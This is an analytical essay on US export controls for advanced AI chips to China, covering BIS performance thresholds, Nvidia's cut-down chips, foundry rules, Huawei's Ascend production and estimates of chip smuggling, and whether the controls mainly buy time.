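The old link-speed test's one merit was that it spared gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, has a TPP of about 5,285, more than the A100, but the 2022 rule did not cover it because it has no fast link to other cards. When BIS dropped link speed to cover the A800, it needed another way to distinguish gaming cards from data-centre chips.

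BIS based the control partly on whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. A chip that is not, and has a TPP below 4,800, is not subject to the control. ST&R's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* noted that BIS created a notification requirement for the few gaming chips above that threshold, so a seller could notify the government of a shipment instead of applying for a full licence.

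Nvidia preferred to get below the line. Its RTX 4090D for China has about 11 per cent fewer processing cores. It performs around 588.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives:

588.5 × 8 = 4,708

Nvidia said the loss in demanding games was about 5 per cent. The RTX 5090D, the next generation's Chinese version, scored about 4,750 on the same measure.

The "designed or marketed" test partly brings back the question of purpose, but it depends on the maker's purpose rather than the buyer's. That purpose is easy to check because Nvidia's brochures are public, but buyers can easily ignore it. In November 2023, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese workshops were taking 4090s apart and refitting the chips on boards suited to AI servers. A stricter test would cover those cards, but it would also cover many that people use for gaming.

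### A notice for the H20, a licence for the H200

In April 2025 the government turned to a catch-all control to restrict the H20. It told Nvidia in an "is informed" notice that exporting the chip to China required a licence because of the risk that it would be used in, or diverted to, a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers.

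Since 2022 the EAR has restricted sales for supercomputers in China, which it defines by the power of the whole system, including 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within a fixed volume. An H20 does about 44 trillion:

200,000 ÷ 44 ≈ 4,545

Any customer that installs about 4,500 of these chips close together has therefore built a supercomputer in the legal sense, whether it uses them for weather forecasts or shopping advice. The notice closed the gap within days, and the wording "a combination" gave designers no exact figure to stay below. But it worked because the government had defined the forbidden use by size, and nearly every large AI customer would build a system that big, while far fewer would use the chips for weapons.

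In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20, the same chip it had blocked in April. It began issuing them in August, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD could sell the MI325X there, in return for a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, so BIS had set the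 limits to fit these two existing chips, whereas Nvidia had earlier designed chips to stay below the limits.

BIS also made it hard to design a new chip for this opening. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant must explain any change in its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before export. China and Macau together may receive no more than half as many units as the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. These conditions address the A800 problem better than any formula BIS had tried, but the rule allows much more powerful chips.

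The limits decide only how BIS reviews an application, so a lot depends on the officials. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Yet Kessler had told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping such chips to China (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

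### What a chip factory can check

Nvidia knows what its own chips can do, but a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC may not know the performance of the chips it makes for other companies. BIS found that customers could understate a design's performance, that contracts could forbid the manufacturer to analyse the design file, and that the file could be hard to interpret anyway. A customer could also have the chip packaged elsewhere, in a product that exceeded the limits.

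In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a factory or packaging company exports a processor or other logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometre" generation or a later one, the law presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. That covers most phone processors as well as AI chips. The 2025 rule allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer was on a government-approved list, or met interim criteria based on its location and reporting.
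- The factory packaged the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirmed the same.

The limit was to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. The transistor count is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre by the chip's area. The manufacturer knows both figures and doesn't have to rely on its customer for them.

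Transistor count is only a rough guide to performance, though. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors. Scaled down to 30 billion, the same design would have a TPP of roughly 2,800 and the same performance density of 6.0, which is still over the 2023 limits. The chip would legally need a licence, but a factory relying on transistor count might not know that.

In November 2026 BIS kept the presumption but removed some of the ways around it. Morrison Foerster explains that designers that are neither approved nor authorised lose some of these options, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. TSMC can no longer clear affected Chinese designs by checking their computing power, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TSMC has halted those customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtain US licences. They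 can generally still order from its older 28- and 40-nanometre lines if the chips use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. The US government's list of approved designers includes no mainland Chinese firm.

The change makes evasion harder, because a shell company can misstate a chip's performance more easily than it can get onto a government list. It also removes the way to show that a harmless chip is harmless. Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the rules threaten chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. As under the data-centre rule, the location of the customer's headquarters now matters more than anything about its product.

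### What a cut-down chip costs its buyer

Critics can cite this history as proof that thresholds always let some capable chips through. Defenders reply that a buyer who settles for a weaker chip still loses some capability. The size of that loss depends on which feature the designer had to cut to stay below the threshold.

The 2022 rule hampered buyers only slightly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days. It reported setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, to handle communication, and designing the model to limit traffic between servers. The rule accounts for only part of that 15 per cent, since an H100 would also have needed some units for communication. The workarounds took engineers' time, but DeepSeek had to develop them only once, and it published the methods.

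The 2023 rule cost far more for training. If raw processing speed is the bottleneck, the same job on 2,048 H20s takes:

57 × (15,824 ÷ 2,368) ≈ 381 days

The H20's faster links and memory would recover some of the lost performance. A rich buyer could also install more chips, but it would have to pay for perhaps six times as many, plus the buildings and power to run them. For answering users' questions, however, using the H20 sometimes meant no loss of performance.

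Thresholds can slow a rival's training considerably when they restrict the right feature, but BIS took a year to find out that link speed was the wrong one. Adding more features to the test catches more substitutes, but also more gaming cards and phone chips. The 2023 correction did not recover the H800s Nvidia had already sold, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s the following year.

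## Whether a refused buyer can get computing power elsewhere

If BIS refuses a licence for an H100, the Chinese buyer can look for another supplier instead of buying a cut-down American chip. American export law uses the term "foreign availability" for supply from such sources, and Part 768 of the EAR sets out a formal test for it. A foreign source, which may be a factory in the buyer's own country, must offer an item of comparable quality. The item must be available in fact, and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that these conditions are met, the government should drop the control or grant the licence, unless the President decides that doing so would damage national security.

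Congress addressed foreign availability in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 includes a weaker version, which states that unilateral controls on goods widely available abroad are generally less effective. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations sets out a procedure for assessing foreign availability, but it covers only items that BIS controls for "national security" reasons. In 2022 BIS controlled AI chips for "regional stability" instead, so a chipmaker could not use the procedure to challenge that control. The Part 768 test is still a useful checklist because it requires both sufficient quantity and comparable quality, and a country may have plenty of poor chips or only a few good ones.

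### Few makers, one very large customer

Chip controls start with an advantage over nuclear controls because a refused buyer has fewer other suppliers to turn to. Sastry and colleagues note that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making AI chips have only one. The Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, TSMC also does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, share the market for high-bandwidth memory.

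Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The study gives high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100. Six makers of equal size would score:

6 × (100 ÷ 6)² ≈ 1,667

Fifty-nine makers would score about 170, so even the nuclear item with the fewest makers is probably much easier to buy from another supplier than the memory in an AI chip.

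These figures cover only current sellers and leave out those who could start selling. When governments wrote the catch-alls, most of the weapons programmes they had in mind belonged to states like Iraq, which had little advanced industry and had to import. (Even then, North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal procurement networks.) China, by contrast, already has chip designers, factories and memory makers. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) added that China's home market is big enough to provide economies of scale that South Korea and Taiwan could reach only by exporting.

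### What Huawei can make in 2026

China's main alternative to Nvidia is the Ascend line of chips from Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. To compare chips of different power, it converts them into H100-equivalents, mostly by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. That gives Huawei 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million:

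880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent

Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It comes much closer on memory bandwidth. If it sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets as much bandwidth per dollar as from Nvidia's current B300. The Ascend may therefore be a tolerable substitute for some buyers who want to run models, provided they can get one.

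Most of them can't, and the main reason is memory. Epoch AI built its estimate by working out where the memory for each Ascend would come from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower conventional memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | old Samsung stock and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

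About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei cannot legally replace. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. The third row is also doubtful. Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source.

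The processors come increasingly from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC needs around three for similar chips. Even so, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck. It put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and estimated that 20,000 would yield millions of Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that go into the chips. On that forecast, SMIC could make more processors than Huawei can find memory for.

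Other estimates of the number of chips differ a good deal. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited people familiar with Huawei's plans, who expected up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. The 910C and the 950 each use two dies, so that would make at most 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's figure. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire used Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps and multiplied each chip's TPP by an assumed number of units. In his high scenario, Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, with 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a figure of less than 1 per cent, but it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's American competitors.

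Forecasters have already revised the unit counts upward once. In December 2025 McGuire called 800,000 chips for that year an aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now treats 800,000 as its ordinary estimate for 2025. The revision hardly affects this forecast, because doubling 2 per cent of Nvidia's output still gives only 4 per cent.

In September, Huawei brought forward the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its rivals need the same scarce memory. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware expects memory to be an obstacle.

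### A market without Nvidia

Market shares give a very different impression. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the two firms in June as set to dominate it. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that figure as analysts' forecast. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company's share in China has fallen to zero.

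According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, Beijing barred Chinese companies from buying two cut-down Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, but left open the possibility of buying better chips that China could not yet copy. McGuire thinks Beijing almost certainly refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain those better chips. Its motive could equally have been to guarantee Huawei some customers, or both.

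A 90 per cent share of the Chinese market is poor evidence of foreign availability. If Nvidia sells nothing in China, Chinese firms will hold nearly the whole market however few chips they make. The legal test is about quantity, and China makes far too few chips to meet it.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics of the controls accept much of this and point to longer-term effects. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that blocking the H20 would speed up China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry and cost American firms the revenue they need to develop their next products. Sastry and colleagues, who are friendlier to controls, also expect them to strengthen the incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement.

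A company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, where it will plausibly find software faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could eventually make the Ascend much more useful than its specifications suggest. Progress has been slow so far. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

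Allen replies that China did not need export controls to catch up in other industries. The United States put none on the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla's Shanghai factory helped build up local suppliers that now serve its competitors. Foreign chip-equipment makers similarly helped their Chinese customers before October 2022 by training their staff and sometimes doing contract research for them.

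These comparisons contradict the claim that China substitutes quickly only when Washington provokes it. But they can't show that controls don't speed up substitution, because nobody can observe how the Chinese solar industry would have developed under an embargo. Allen warns against reading too much into such examples and puts more weight on how hard a technology is to make. He cites a 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research, which he takes to show that the complexity of each part of the chip industry predicted China's progress better than the controls did. That is closer to a fair test, but Washington tends to control the parts that China finds hardest, so slow progress there could come from either the controls or the difficulty.

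Allen cites the case of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full time to removing American technology from its production, although no significant American controls applied to the company. The company acted because it feared such controls. Washington had cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, in April 2018, and Chinese leaders treated that as a turning point. The case supports the critics at least as well as it supports Allen, because punishing one firm was enough to make another look for new suppliers.

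He grants most of this. He thinks the controls did strengthen Chinese companies' and officials' desire for self-reliance, but that building an industry takes more than desire. Huawei's history is the best evidence for that. In 2019 it launched a 7-nanometre AI chip, made by TSMC, a year before Nvidia's first. In 2020 American rules cut it off from TSMC. Huawei had every incentive to replace TSMC and a great deal of state support, but six years later its best chip has half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, and Epoch AI found that much of its production had relied on TSMC dies obtained in breach of the controls.

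The critics therefore have a stronger case against controls on finished chips than against controls on the machines that make them. A buyer who is refused an H20 will buy from Huawei instead, but refusing to sell EUV machines limits how many buyers Huawei can supply.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling hardly counts as foreign availability, since smuggled chips are the American chips that the rule covers, and buyers want them for that reason. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled chips may resell at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Few companies would pay that much if they could get enough Ascend chips to do the same job.

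The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) made the first careful estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China. It put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers collected press reports and online listings, then modelled the likely number of sellers and the volume each one handled. They called some of the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided 1 to 30 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year for running models, a range too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor problem or a serious failure of the controls.

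Epoch AI's estimate of April 2026 covers everything up to the end of 2025. It puts the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all China's AI computing power. It reached this figure from two directions:

- Starting from exports, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected.
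- Starting from sales inside China, it multiplied the number of sellers by their likely volumes, much as CNAS had done.

The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. Their closeness is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because the second method draws on CNAS and some of the same chips appear in both counts. The first method depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were 10 per cent or 80 per cent, the total would be very different.

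Two cases make up most of the chips in the first count. In one, the Justice Department has charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting about $2.5 billion in servers through a company in another country. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million of these reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors have not proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

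Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules throughout (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

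The admission shows that smuggling happens, but not how much of it there is. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also named intermediaries in third countries and remote access as concerns.

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smugglers had brought three-quarters as much computing power into China by the end of 2025 as Huawei, the country's largest chip designer, will produce in 2026. The two sources combined are still small compared with Nvidia's legal sales to everyone else.

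### Buying time

Whether this means the controls have failed depends on their purpose. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that export controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. Sastry and colleagues raise the possibility that controls on computing power affect when a country gets a capability, rather than whether it does. By contrast, a weapons catch-all fails once a nerve-agent plant gets the pumps it needs.

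Some dangerous uses of AI are like the nerve-agent plant, in that they need a fixed amount of computing power. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. One of the smaller smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list involved 1,776 H100s. If they ran at 30 per cent of their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, they could do that much work in:

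10²³ ÷ (1,776 × 0.3 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 190,000 seconds

That is a little over two days. China could also train general models like those from a few years ago. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which Huawei's entire 2026 output could, on paper, supply in just over three hours. No realistic control on chips will keep a country with China's industry below a fixed threshold of this kind.

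The controls have done much better at a different aim, holding a rival to less computing power than one's own. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it projects that Huawei will produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most about a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China would still have far more computing power than today, since Huawei's output would be at least 13 times what it is now.

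A lead of that sort helps the country ahead only if it uses the time, and that country can also give the lead away by selling chips. McGuire calculated that if Washington had let Nvidia ship three million H200s to China in 2026, they would have provided more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so by Epoch AI's measure the shipment would have provided more than three times as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.
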